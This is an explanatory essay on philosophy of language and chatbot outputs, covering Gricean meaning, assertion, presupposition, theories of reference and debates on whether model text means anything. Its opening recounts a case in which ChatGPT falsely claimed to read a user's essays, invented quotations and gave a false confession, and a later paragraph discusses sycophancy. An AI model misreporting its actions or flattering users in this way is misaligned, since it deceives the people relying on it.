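# Philosophy of language and AI outputs: meaning, intention, assertion and hallucinated context

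## What there is to interpret in a chatbot's answer

The philosophy of language studies how words stand for things, what people mean by the sentences they utter, and what they do in uttering them. Philosophers developed its theories with human speakers in mind. Chatbots now produce a great deal of fluent text too, and philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about how much of those theories applies to it. A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of a text. A chatbot is a language model that a company has trained further and deployed to answer people. "Output" means the text a chatbot produces, and leaves open whether that text is speech.

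In early June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Stone and Stojnić (2026) retell it at length in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. Guinzburg wanted help choosing which of her essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT's output included an invitation to send over "those pieces" and a promise to help find the strongest. When she asked how it would know, the answer was that it would read them "the same way an editor or agent would" and look for qualities such as originality and clarity. She then pasted in a link to an essay on the website Medium. The reply included thanks for the essay and praise for it as "a stunning piece" written with "unflinching emotional clarity".

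ChatGPT gave more praise and offered to draft part of the letter to the agent, which Guinzburg had never asked for. Eventually she grew suspicious and asked whether it was actually reading the essays, adding that she was surprised it hadn't mentioned Madonna or Instagram. ChatGPT replied, "I am actually reading them—every word," and praised "that Madonna line" and a description of Instagram as "a collective adolescent breakdown". Guinzburg answered that she had written no such lines.

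ChatGPT's next explanation looked like a confession and included a promise to be fully honest with her. According to this output, Medium posts usually open without trouble, but the newsletter site Substack is more restricted, and an attempt to open one essay there had failed. That was supposedly why Madonna and Instagram had gone unmentioned. Stone and Stojnić say this was false too, because ChatGPT had not read the Medium essays either. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, writing in *LLMs* the same month, said only that it had probably not opened the links. Screenshots show the conversation but not what the software fetched, so their conclusion is an inference, though the invented quotations strongly support it.

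A reader can ask whether "it" in the sentence "it's a stunning piece" refers to Guinzburg's essay at all, since the essay apparently never reached the program. A reader can also ask whether anybody meant the sentence, and if so, whether it was the program or the company. A third question is whether the sentence was a claim that somebody could have to defend or take back, or only had the grammar of one. The sentence also presupposes that there is an essay and that whoever is praising it has read it.

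These questions can have different answers. Someone might hold that the sentence is about the essay but deny that anyone meant it. Stone and Stojnić argue that chatbot sentences have their ordinary meanings, but they set aside the question of whether a chatbot means anything *by* them, which they consider harder.

### What a sentence says and what a speaker means

People's words often don't match their intentions. Stone and Stojnić describe Dr. X, who wants a nurse to give a patient, Mary, her medication at six o'clock. Dr. X looks at a wristwatch, points at Room 9, and says that "she" should have her medication in two hours. But Mary has swapped rooms with another patient, Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago, at four. The nurse gives the medicine to Jane at the wrong time, and can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

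Philosophers describe such cases by distinguishing two kinds of meaning. *Sentence meaning* is what a sentence means by the conventions of its language, once context has filled in words such as "she", "that" and "those pieces". *Speaker meaning* is what the speaker intends to get across. On Stone and Stojnić's account, the doctor's sentence was about Jane, but the doctor meant Mary. The two meanings can also differ when no one has made a mistake. Someone who asks "Can you pass the salt?" literally asks about the hearer's abilities, but means that the hearer should pass the salt.

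The standard account of speaker meaning comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. His paper *Meaning* (1957) begins by distinguishing two uses of the verb "mean". When a doctor says that certain spots mean measles, the spots are evidence of the disease, and if the patient turns out not to have measles, the spots did not mean measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, and they still mean "full" if the conductor has miscounted. Only this second kind of meaning leaves room for error, and Grice set out to explain it through the intentions of the person who produces the sign.

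Grice held that to mean something, a speaker must intend the audience to believe it and also to recognise that intention. The first intention is not enough by itself. Suppose a man leaves someone else's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect its owner. He intends to produce a belief, but he has not *told* the detective anything, and his plan depends on the detective not noticing his intention.

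That is still too broad. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to recognize that he wants her to believe it, but the head alone is enough to convince her. Grice also compares a photograph with a drawing. If I show Mr. X a photograph of his wife with another man, he will draw his conclusion whatever he thinks of my motives, and he would have done the same if I had left it in his room by accident. If I draw the scene instead, his conclusion depends on whether he thinks I am informing him or just doodling.

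The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* sets out the result as three conditions. A speaker means that *p* by an utterance if and only if, for some audience, the speaker intends:

- (a) that the utterance should lead the audience to believe that *p*;
- (b) that the audience should recognise intention (a);
- (c) that this recognition should be the audience's reason for believing that *p*.

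An intention with this structure is a *communicative intention*. For requests, the intended effect is an action rather than a belief. For example, a person who points at a chair may intend the hearer to sit down, and to do so partly because the hearer sees that this is what the pointing is for.

Grice held that speakers rarely plan their remarks in this way, although his analysis sounds as if it requires them to. Observers assume that speakers intend what people normally convey by their words, unless there is good reason to suppose otherwise. The encyclopedia lists several cases that are still awkward for the analysis. A pupil who tells the teacher that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815 is not trying to make the teacher believe it, since the teacher already knows. A station employee who reads out the departures may not care whether any passenger believes them. Both seem to mean what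 they say, so condition (a) needs repair, and defenders of Grice have proposed ways to do it. A larger dispute concerns whether a sentence needs any intention behind it to mean something.

### Force, assertion and what speakers take for granted

Someone can understand a sentence and still not know how to take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. Predicting, commanding and threatening are *speech acts*, things people do in saying something. The *force* of an utterance is the kind of speech act it is used to perform. Content can stay the same while force varies. "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" share the idea of the door being shut, but a speaker would use the first to ask, the second to order and the third to claim.

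A sentence's grammar is only a rough guide to its force. ChatGPT's output included a question to Guinzburg about whether she wanted a paragraph written for her letter. From a human assistant, that question would have been an offer.

Assertion is the speech act of claiming that something is the case. Philosophers often say that a person who asserts something "presents it as true", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* points out that this phrase is too broad. In a sense, it also fits a guess or an obsolete label on a bottle. A fuller definition adds that the speaker can be held accountable for the claim. Someone who asserts that the pub is open can be asked "How do you know?" and may have to withdraw the claim later.

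Meaning and truth are not enough for assertion. If a technician in a windowless room tests a microphone by saying "It's raining" when it happens to be raining outside, the technician has said something true but asserted nothing.

Sentences also carry information that they do not state. "Martha regrets drinking John's home brew" implies that Martha drank it, and so does "Martha doesn't regret drinking John's home brew". Something that a sentence takes for granted is called a *presupposition*, and the usual test for one is whether it remains when the sentence is negated. A single word can carry a presupposition. In "That goes back there", said of a box, the word "back" takes for granted that the box was there before.

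A speaker can sometimes cancel the implication by saying more. "John didn't manage to stop in time" suggests that John tried, but the speaker can add that he didn't even try. Partly for this reason, many philosophers attribute presuppositions to speakers as well as to sentences. In a 1973 definition quoted by Stone and Stojnić, Robert Stalnaker proposed that speakers presuppose something when they are disposed to talk as if they take it for granted and as if they assume their audience recognises this. Because they need only talk "as if", speakers can presuppose something they don't believe.

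The *common ground* of a conversation is what the parties take for granted together, including what each expects the others to take for granted. Two flatmates can ask each other "Did you feed the dog?" without first establishing that there is a dog, which of them owns it, or where it is. A visitor who overhears the question still learns that there is a dog.

Both sides of Guinzburg's exchange with ChatGPT are full of presuppositions. Her surprise that the reply had not mentioned Madonna presupposed that Madonna was in the essay. ChatGPT's phrase "when I tried to access" presupposed an attempt, so even its apparent confession introduced a new event without asserting it. Praise works similarly. "It's a stunning piece" suggests that whoever produced the sentence has read the piece, and "It isn't a stunning piece" suggests it just as strongly. Stone and Stojnić treat acquaintance with the essay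 as a requirement for using such words, which makes the praise defective however good the essay is.

### How a chatbot produces text

Sentences produced by older computer systems are easier to interpret. A sign at a railway station uses a record of the trains, and its designers decided in advance which words would express which entries. A chatbot generally has no such record. No designer decided that ChatGPT should refer to Guinzburg's essays as "those pieces", or that there was anything to report about them.

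To produce an answer, the software first divides text into pieces, some of them whole words and others fragments of words. Each piece has its own number, and the model works on the numbers. Engineers call these pieces "tokens". In philosophy, however, a *token* is a particular occurrence of a general *type*. The name "Madrid" is one type, and it has two tokens in the sentence "Madrid is still Madrid". A whole sentence or a spoken word can be a token in this sense, and so can one occurrence of an engineer's piece. Asking which word a chatbot has "tokened" therefore means asking which word it produced, not how the software divided the text.

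In the first and largest stage of training, engineers have the model predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the internet, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the predictions. Some of these numbers form a long list for each piece of text, reflecting which other pieces it tends to appear with. Others control attention, which lets the model's treatment of one piece depend on others in the same text. Stone and Stojnić illustrate the effect with the word "racket". At first the model cannot usefully distinguish one "racket" from another. As training proceeds, it comes to represent occurrences near "tennis" and "serve" differently from those near "din" and "banging", because separating them improves its predictions.

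To produce an answer, the model assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. The software picks one, usually partly at random, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the model produces a signal to stop. After "Thank you for sharing that—it's a stunning", a word such as "piece" is likely whether or not the essay is in the text that the model is working from.

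A model with only this training continues texts and does not reliably answer people, so companies train it further on human judgments. In the method that Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022, as Stone and Stojnić summarise it, raters judge possible replies, a second program (the *reward model*) learns to predict which replies the raters prefer, and engineers tune the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scores highly. Ouyang and colleagues wanted helpful, honest and harmless replies, but the score reflects everything that raters like, and raters sometimes like being agreed with. Sharma and colleagues, whom Stone and Stojnić cite, found that many chatbots gave warmer feedback on things the user had a stake in, and often abandoned correct answers when the user challenged them. AI researchers call this tendency *sycophancy*, and it is a plausible source of the praise that Guinzburg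 received.

Training also leaves the model with many patterns and facts about the world, but all it has about the current conversation is the text that the software supplies. This text usually begins with a *system prompt*, a set of instructions from the company that runs the chatbot, and continues with the exchange so far. Some systems add documents retrieved by a search, or the results of tools such as a web browser or a calculator, and some have the model write out intermediate reasoning before the answer that the user reads. The model receives all of this in the same form, as one long sequence of pieces of text.

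A link pasted into the conversation is a short string of characters in that sequence. Unless another part of the system opens the page and adds its text, the model has only the address. People were slow to realise this. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Misconceptions about large language models*, described seeing many users paste in a web address and ask for a summary at a time when ChatGPT could not open web pages. By the time of Guinzburg's conversation some models could, and Marcus thought that one of them, OpenAI's o3, might have done better with her links.

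So the sentence "I am actually reading them" might be true of one system and false of another, though a user sees no difference on the screen. In Guinzburg's case, the essay was probably missing from the sequence. Her question was in it, with the words "Madonna" and "Instagram", and both words appeared in the next reply, attached to lines she had not written.

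## Whether the words in an output refer to things in the world

*Reference* is the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. When Guinzburg typed the name "Madonna" to ChatGPT, it presumably referred to the singer. Philosophers disagree about whether the name still referred to anything when it appeared in ChatGPT's reply.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two cases adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In the first, ants crossing the sand at a picnic happen to leave a trail that looks like the English sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, Luke, a friend who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. Luke is wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved this, not Giuseppe Peano. But Luke could only be wrong about Peano if his word "Peano" referred to Peano. The ants have made no mistake, because their trail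 isn't about anybody. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the words a language model produces are more like the ants' trail or Luke's text. They leave aside whether the model itself refers to anyone.

### The argument from form

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. As *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) summarises their definitions, form is anything observable about language, such as marks, pixels or bytes, and meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, especially a communicative intention. Bender and Koller illustrated the argument with a very intelligent octopus. In Koch's retelling in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), the octopus learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. It may learn to use the word "coconut" just as they do, but it has never been on land and can't connect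 the word with coconuts.

This argument is about what a system can learn. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that Bender and Koller did not directly consider whether such a system could still *produce* meaningful language, and many later writers have conflated the two questions.

The worry is older than language models. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) traces it to Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 described the "symbol grounding problem" for computer programs that manipulate symbols according to rules. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every entry leads only to other entries, never to the things the words refer to. A person who already reads Chinese can find meaning in the dictionary, but that meaning comes from the reader. Harnad asked how a program's symbols could mean something without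 a reader to interpret them.

A language model represents words as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Vectors are less arbitrary than dictionary entries because they reflect how people use the words. But they still record how words relate to other words, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think a version of Harnad's problem remains, which they call the vector grounding problem. Researchers use "grounding" for several things, including ties to perception and movement, but Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the link between a representation and the thing it represents to be central.

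Bender and Koller wrote about systems that learned from text alone, but most leading chatbots now also take images, and some models control robots. This may not change whether their words refer to things in the world. A model that handles images typically learns from images paired with captions, and training adjusts it until matching images and captions have similar vectors. A photograph of a coconut has a physical connection with a coconut that the word lacks, but the training still teaches the model which items go together. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for reference.

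Names show why perception might not be necessary for reference. Nobody alive has seen Aristotle, and a robot with good cameras could not see him either. If historians can still talk about Aristotle, something other than perception connects the name to the man.

### How a name reaches its bearer

One traditional answer, which Saul Kripke attributed to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, is that a name refers to whoever fits the description speakers associate with it. On this view, "Barack Obama" refers to Obama because the description people associate with that name is true of him and of nobody else.

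Luke's message is a counterexample of the kind Kripke used. Suppose everything Luke knows about Peano comes from a one-sentence article saying that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. That description fits Gödel, so if the description theory were right, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. But it is false. A defender might reply that Luke also has the description "the man whose contemporaries called him Peano". Mandelkern and Linzen answer with a variation of Kripke's, in which contemporaries called both men "Georg Kreisel" and later generations gave them the names we use. Luke would still be talking about Peano.

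Kripke's own picture, usually called the causal theory of names, begins with a baptism. Somebody gives a person a name, either by pointing or by a description, such as "whoever wrote this letter". Others hear the name and pass it on, forming a chain. Each new speaker, Kripke wrote, must intend to use the name with the same reference as the person he heard it from. A man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark lacks that intention, so he starts a new chain. As long as the chain is unbroken, someone who heard the name "Richard Feynman" in a marketplace can use it to refer to the physicist, even if he can't remember who said it and couldn't tell Feynman from another physicist, Murray Gell-Mann.

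Putnam reached a similar conclusion about words for kinds of stuff. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that looks exactly like Earth. Its rivers hold a clear liquid that its inhabitants drink and call "water", but the liquid is made of another chemical, XYZ, instead of H2O. Before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, an Earth person and a Twin Earth person would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", so their beliefs can't make the two words differ. Yet the words do differ, because a visitor from Earth could truly say that there is no water on Twin Earth, only something that looks like it. When chemists later discovered that water was H2O, they did not change what the word meant. The two words differ because each community had a different liquid around it when it used the word.

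Putnam also noticed how much speakers rely on each other. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, he has said something false, so his word "beech" refers to beeches even though nothing in his head distinguishes them from elms. This is partly because he defers to people who know trees. *Externalism* is the view that what a word refers to depends on such facts about its history and surroundings, not only on what is in the speaker's mind.

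### Whether a model inherits the reference of its words

Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models. The text in a model's training data came from people who were using "Peano" to refer to Peano, so it has a history that leads back to him and isn't the bare form that the octopus argument assumes a model receives. The text has this history whether or not the model has access to it, and Luke has no access to it. If a model trains on the article that Luke read and then produces his sentence, its ignorance of Peano can't by itself stop its word from referring, because Luke is just as ignorant and his word still refers.

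They add a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen connected to his brain. He gradually learns to exchange messages and one day sends "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that his words are about the world outside. Because Izzy has a human mind, his case shows only that isolation from things need not prevent reference.

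Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community as Luke does. They do not claim to have proved that models' words refer, and they accept that membership may require at least an implicit intention to use words as the community does. They warn against asking more of models than of small children, who refer to things without any theory of reference.

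In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Ostertag replies that a word's history cannot settle its reference. A good answer to "Why this and not that?" has to mention something that makes the difference. History can explain why "water" refers to H2O and not XYZ, since there was no XYZ in the word's past. But it can't explain why "water" refers to H2O and not oxygen, because oxygen was also present wherever people used the word for H2O.

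An externalist could say that other speakers defer to chemists, who would never apply "water" to pure oxygen. Ostertag answers that chemists also ask for a glass of water, which is not pure H2O, and that even in the laboratory their standards vary with the experiment. To know which of the chemists' uses to follow, speakers would need the beliefs and abilities that a purely historical theory was supposed to do without.

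This is a serious difficulty for a theory of how "water" first got its reference, but it is less damaging to the claim about models. However people came to use "water" to refer to H2O, they did so before anyone collected the training text, and a model that inherits the word need not establish its reference again, just as Luke didn't establish the reference of "Peano". Ostertag's other objection is more relevant because it concerns inheritance itself. In Kripke's account, each new speaker in the causal chain must also *intend* to keep the reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make the same objection in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Ostertag grants that nothing in principle prevents models' words from referring if models can have such intentions or if reference doesn't require them.

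Koch tries to show that a language model can use a name to refer to something even if, as he assumes for the sake of argument, it has no mental states. He holds that the intention to use a name as others do ensures that a new speaker continues the existing use and doesn't start another, as someone does by naming an aardvark "Napoleon". People rarely think about this after they have learned a name. It is enough that they don't decide to use it differently. A model cannot decide to use "Napoleon" for an aardvark, and its developers built it to continue the patterns of use in its training text. For Koch, this design ensures that the model continues the existing use of a name, as an intention does for a human speaker.

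*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a reply to Koch, objects that training treats texts as data about sequences of words, not as statements about people, much as a researcher might count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy without caring what Kant meant. The essay supports this partly with ChatGPT's own explanations of how it works, which are weak evidence, though the description of training is broadly right. The comparison with counting is less convincing. The number of times Kant wrote "and" would hardly change if he had defended different views, whereas a model's sentences about Peano depend heavily on what people have said about Peano, and would be different if people had used the name for someone else. This dependence provides at least some of the continuity Koch needs. The essay concludes that outputs can be true or false for a different reason, namely that programmers designed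 the system to give true answers, as engineers design a thermostat to display the temperature.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), thinks Koch has taken an unnecessarily difficult route. He starts from J. L. Austin's idea of a *phatic act*, the act of uttering words as words of a certain language, in keeping with its grammar. Green can say "Mbwa anabweka", which is Swahili for "the dog barks", without knowing what it means. If he treats "mbwa" as a noun and "anabweka" as a verb, he has performed a phatic act, and "mbwa" still refers to dogs when he says it. Dust that settles on the floor in the shape of the same letters contains no words, because grammar played no part in how it got there. Models are highly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their ordinary meanings. His argument also covers words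 such as "not" and "every", which nobody introduced by baptising something.

In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that phatic acts also require intentions. Austin defines a phatic act as uttering words *as belonging to* a vocabulary, and a person who coughs and makes a noise just like "go" has not said "go". Koch also makes up a name, "Buguhajorishka", and supposes that, unknown to him, somebody really has it. He speaks grammatical English when he uses the name, but he has not referred to that person, so grammar can't be all that ties a name to its bearer. Koch seems right about names, though Green may still be right that grammar helps to distinguish a sentence from a pattern in the dust. Green's account needs something like Koch's to explain which person a name picks out.

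Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject externalism for people as well as for machines. They are internalists, who hold that words prompt the mind to call up and combine concepts, and that people, not words, refer to things. They argue that histories of use explain reference for only a narrow class of words, such as "Peano" and "water". The history of "democracy" does not begin with an object, and "here" depends on the speaker's location, which a language model does not obviously have. They also think it obvious that nothing would follow from the fluent output of a model trained only on photographs of accidental ant trails. But Mandelkern and Linzen could agree, because accidental trails have no history of use for the model to inherit.

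The limit on the kinds of words is a fair criticism, and it matters for sentences like ChatGPT's "I am actually reading them", because nobody can work out from the history of the word "I" what it stands for. The two sides disagree less about names than they seem to. Baggio and Murphy want people to be able to say that a chatbot's biography of Peano contains falsehoods, which they see is impossible if its sentences have nothing to do with Peano. They therefore suggest that an output can be *about* Peano, in the sense of having him as its subject matter, although neither the model nor its words refer to him. This gives someone checking the biography nearly everything that reference was supposed to provide.

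### Books, copies and newly coined names

A library book can refer to Shakespeare even though the library has no opinions about him. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, calling them a "cultural technology" that passes on what people have written. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call their version of this view *bibliotechnism*. Bibliotechnists hold that models are such a technology and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, any meaning in the outputs must be *derivative*, which means it comes from the meaning of text that people produced.

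Copies have derivative meaning even when nobody intended to make them. If a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. But models produce sentences that are not copies of anything. Lederman and Mahowald address this difficulty by comparing simpler programs. One picks single words at random from a collection of texts. Each word is a copy and keeps its reference, but if the program happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence as a whole means nothing, because only luck put the words in that order. Another program replaces the names in an existing sentence with other names. It might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false and perhaps has never been written before, but is meaningful because the program reliably preserves the structure of a sentence that somebody wrote.

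Language models are more like the second program. They are trained on intelligible text and nearly always produce intelligible text, but they would produce gibberish if trained on it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a model's new sentences can inherit their words from the training text, along with the "glue" that holds the words together. A sentence can inherit its words in this way even if it is false.

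Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem that they find harder. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person, and state some facts. The output described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody in the training data used it for him, so the output had no existing reference to inherit. They think the problem is harder still if a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, because those parts did not exist before it drew them.

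A bibliotechnist could look for some other human being whose intentions give the name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- *The people who rated answers during training.* Coelho Mollo and Millière give this kind of training an important role in connecting models to the world. But models without it also produce text that seems meaningful.
- *The developers.* One team might build a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another might build the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful names.
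- *The user.* A machine that generated random prompts could produce the same request by chance, and "Marion Starlight" would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- *The reader.* This is the most promising candidate, but it makes meaning too cheap. If a frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only before wet weather, listeners could learn from it, and yet the croak would not be a word.

On standard theories, a person who introduces a name must intend it to refer to someone. If the model had intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, there would be no puzzle about how the name can refer to him. Lederman and Mahowald treat this as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least on philosophical views that attribute such states to anything whose behaviour those states explain well.

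The evidence is only as strong as the impression that the new name refers. Readers recognise Robespierre from the descriptions of the pamphlet, the Committee and the execution, which consist of old words with inherited meanings, and they would recognise him equally well if the name were left blank. Koch, who attributes no intentions to models, allows that models could in principle introduce names by description for users to adopt. A bibliotechnist can also deny that coined names refer and keep the rest of the theory. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with that option, although they consider it a drawback to call apparently meaningful text meaningless.

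### A true statement, a false one and an invented case

Suppose a chatbot's answer includes the sentence "Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete". An externalist who accepts the inheritance argument would say that the name refers to Gödel and the sentence is true. Baggio and Murphy would say that the sentence is about Gödel, and someone who thinks that outputs are bare form would say that readers supply the whole connection to him. People who hold any of these views can still use the sentence to answer an exam question.

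The two views differ more when the output is "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". If "Peano" refers to Peano, this sentence is false in the same way as Luke's, and the mistake is in the output. If the name refers to nothing and the sentence is about nothing, the output contains no mistake, and the falsehood arises only when someone interprets it. That is strange, because people who check a chatbot's biography against the archives think they are finding errors that were already there. This is a good reason to want outputs to have reference, or at least subject matter, but it does not explain how they get it.

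Suppose a chatbot answers a legal question with "In *Harlow v. Pennant Shipping*, the court held that carriers must store unclaimed baggage for a year", and no such case ever existed. The case name originated in this output, while the other words in the sentence have ordinary histories. Philosophers call a name with no bearer an *empty name*. "Marion Starlight" was also a new name, but the description that accompanied it fit a real person, Robespierre.

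Koch's "Buguhajorishka" example helps with invented citations that happen to match a real case. Suppose a county court once heard a case called *Harlow v. Pennant Shipping*, but no trace of it reached the training data or the conversation. The output would still not be about that case, because only coincidence connects them. If instead the name came from reports of a real case and the output gives the wrong year and ruling, the externalist can say that it refers to the real case and describes it falsely, as Luke misdescribes Peano. So when a reader finds that a citation "doesn't exist" as printed, the name may refer to no case, or the output may misdescribe a real one. The reader has to look at where the name came from to know which.

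A sentence with an empty name can still be meaningful. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that reference can't be all there is to meaning, partly because some terms have no real-world referents. Lawyers understand the sentence about *Harlow* well enough to look for the case. But philosophers have long disagreed about whether such a sentence is false.

In 1905, Russell analysed "The present King of France is bald" as meaning that there is exactly one present King of France and that he is bald, which is false because there is no king. He treated most ordinary names as abbreviated descriptions, so on his account the sentence about *Harlow* means that there is such a case and that its court made a certain ruling. That is false because there is no such case. P. F. Strawson objected in 1950 that someone who uses the phrase "the King of France" presupposes that there is a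 king rather than saying so. When the presupposition is untrue, the question of whether the statement is true or false does not arise, so on this view the sentence about *Harlow* has no truth value.

The difference is clearer when someone denies the sentence. Suppose a second lawyer says, "No, the court in *Harlow* did not require that." Strawson would find this as defective as the original, because it also presupposes that the case exists. Russell could find a true reading of it, roughly "there was no such case with such a ruling", but a listener would probably conclude that the court had ruled the other way. A careful lawyer would say instead that there is no such case, which fits Strawson's view better.

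Russell's view has an advantage with citations, however, because they usually include a description. A full citation gives the parties, the court, the year, and the volume and page of the report. It comes close to stating that a case with all of these features exists, which is false, even though some other case may be printed on that page. It therefore seems reasonable to call the sentence that introduces the invented case false, and to apply Strawson's view to later sentences that build on it, such as "The *Harlow* court also noted an exception for perishable goods". A benchmark that marks every sentence as true or false will count all of these as ordinary errors. But an editor can correct an error about Peano by changing what the sentence says about him, whereas changing the ruling in a sentence about *Harlow* does not correct it, because the case does not exist.

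The same is true of an invented paper, which often has a real scholar's name attached. The name then refers to the scholar, but the title refers to nothing. ChatGPT's phrase "that Madonna line" is similar. On the inheritance view, "Madonna" refers to the singer, but the whole phrase doesn't refer to any line that Guinzburg wrote.

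## Whether a sentence needs an intention behind it to mean something

Kripke thought that a speaker who picks up a name must intend to keep its reference. David Kaplan gave intentions a larger role. He held that the speaker's intention determines which word a sound or a mark is. "Racket" meaning a noise and "racket" meaning a tennis bat are unrelated words, and on Kaplan's view a speaker produces whichever one he intends. Kaplan also held that the word "that" refers to whatever the speaker has in mind, and that pointing at the thing merely makes the intention visible. If he was right, a program without intentions may not produce words at all.

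Stone and Stojnić state the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

- Chatbot text is meaningful.
- Chatbot text can be meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
- Chatbots do not have communicative intentions.

Each of these claims has opponents. In the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", Emily Bender and her colleagues described the meaning readers find in a model's text as an illusion. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that ChatGPT has intentions, as well as beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires intentions, for chatbots or for people. Their view can be tested on human speech without first settling what goes on inside a chatbot.

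### The bat in the window

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the view that a sentence needs an intention behind it to mean something. They begin with an example of ambiguity. Sita sees something in a window, mistakes it for a small flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so her listeners think she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false, which it could be only if "bat" meant the animal. Everything her listeners could observe favoured the other reading, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that her intention helped to settle what the word meant.

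Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", most readers will suppose that Maya had the glasses on. If they learn that Sita needs her red glasses to see far away, they will probably change their minds. Words like "tall" also depend on something unstated. Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, at least 20 centimetres above the average for his age. "Malik is quite tall" is true compared with other five-year-olds and false compared with people in general. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the speaker's intention determines the reading in all these cases. When a model without intentions produces such a sentence, nothing determines a reading, so they conclude that the output is meaningless.

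"Meaningless" is too strong a word for what these examples show. If the window is empty, "A bat is stuck in the window" is false on both readings, and a meaningless sentence could not be false. At most, the examples show that some outputs are indeterminate between two meanings. Many sentences are also much less ambiguous. For example, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has no pronoun, no context-dependent adjective like "tall" and no noun with two common meanings like "bat".

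Hattiangadi and Schoubye anticipate this and offer a more general argument. Sounds and marks have meaning only by convention, and conventions are arbitrary. "Awful" and "bully" no longer mean what they once did, and any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages. Something must therefore determine which conventions govern a particular use. If Sita says "There is something in the boot", she may mean footwear, as a Canadian would, or the storage space at the back of a car, as a British speaker might. They say that her intention determines which variety of English she is speaking, and that every use of every word needs such an intention.

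They don't think speakers can make words mean whatever they like. Among Canadians in Toronto, Sita cannot use "boot" to mean part of a car, because she has no reason to expect anyone to understand her. This qualification is sensible, but it weakens the general argument. If the habits of the people around Sita can rule out a meaning, intentions are not the only thing that connects a string of letters with a particular language. The general argument shows that something has to connect a model's output with English, but not that it must be an intention. The connection could instead be that the output came from a process that people built out of English text.

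### Borrowed meanings and logical words

An externalist can say that a model borrows the meanings of its words from the people who wrote its training text, as Luke borrowed the reference of "Peano". Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing cannot resolve an ambiguity. English speakers use "bat" for both the animal and the equipment, so deferring to English speakers in general does not select either meaning. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a name refers to the main source of the information a system has associated with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, but the model has only one vector for the name. If a famous boxer is the main source of the model's information about "Muhammad", then on Cappelen and Dever's suggestion, a chatbot that tells a different Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer.

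This objection relies on a mistake about how the models work. Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that "bat" receives the same vector whether it stands for a mammal or for sports equipment. That is true of the initial vector. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, attention then gives "bat" different vectors in different contexts, as it does with "racket". The name of a bank customer and the name of a boxer can get different vectors in the same way. However, part of their objection still holds, because a model could sort the uses of "bat" into two groups without either group being about animals. To connect one group with animals, an externalist still has to appeal to the history of the word.

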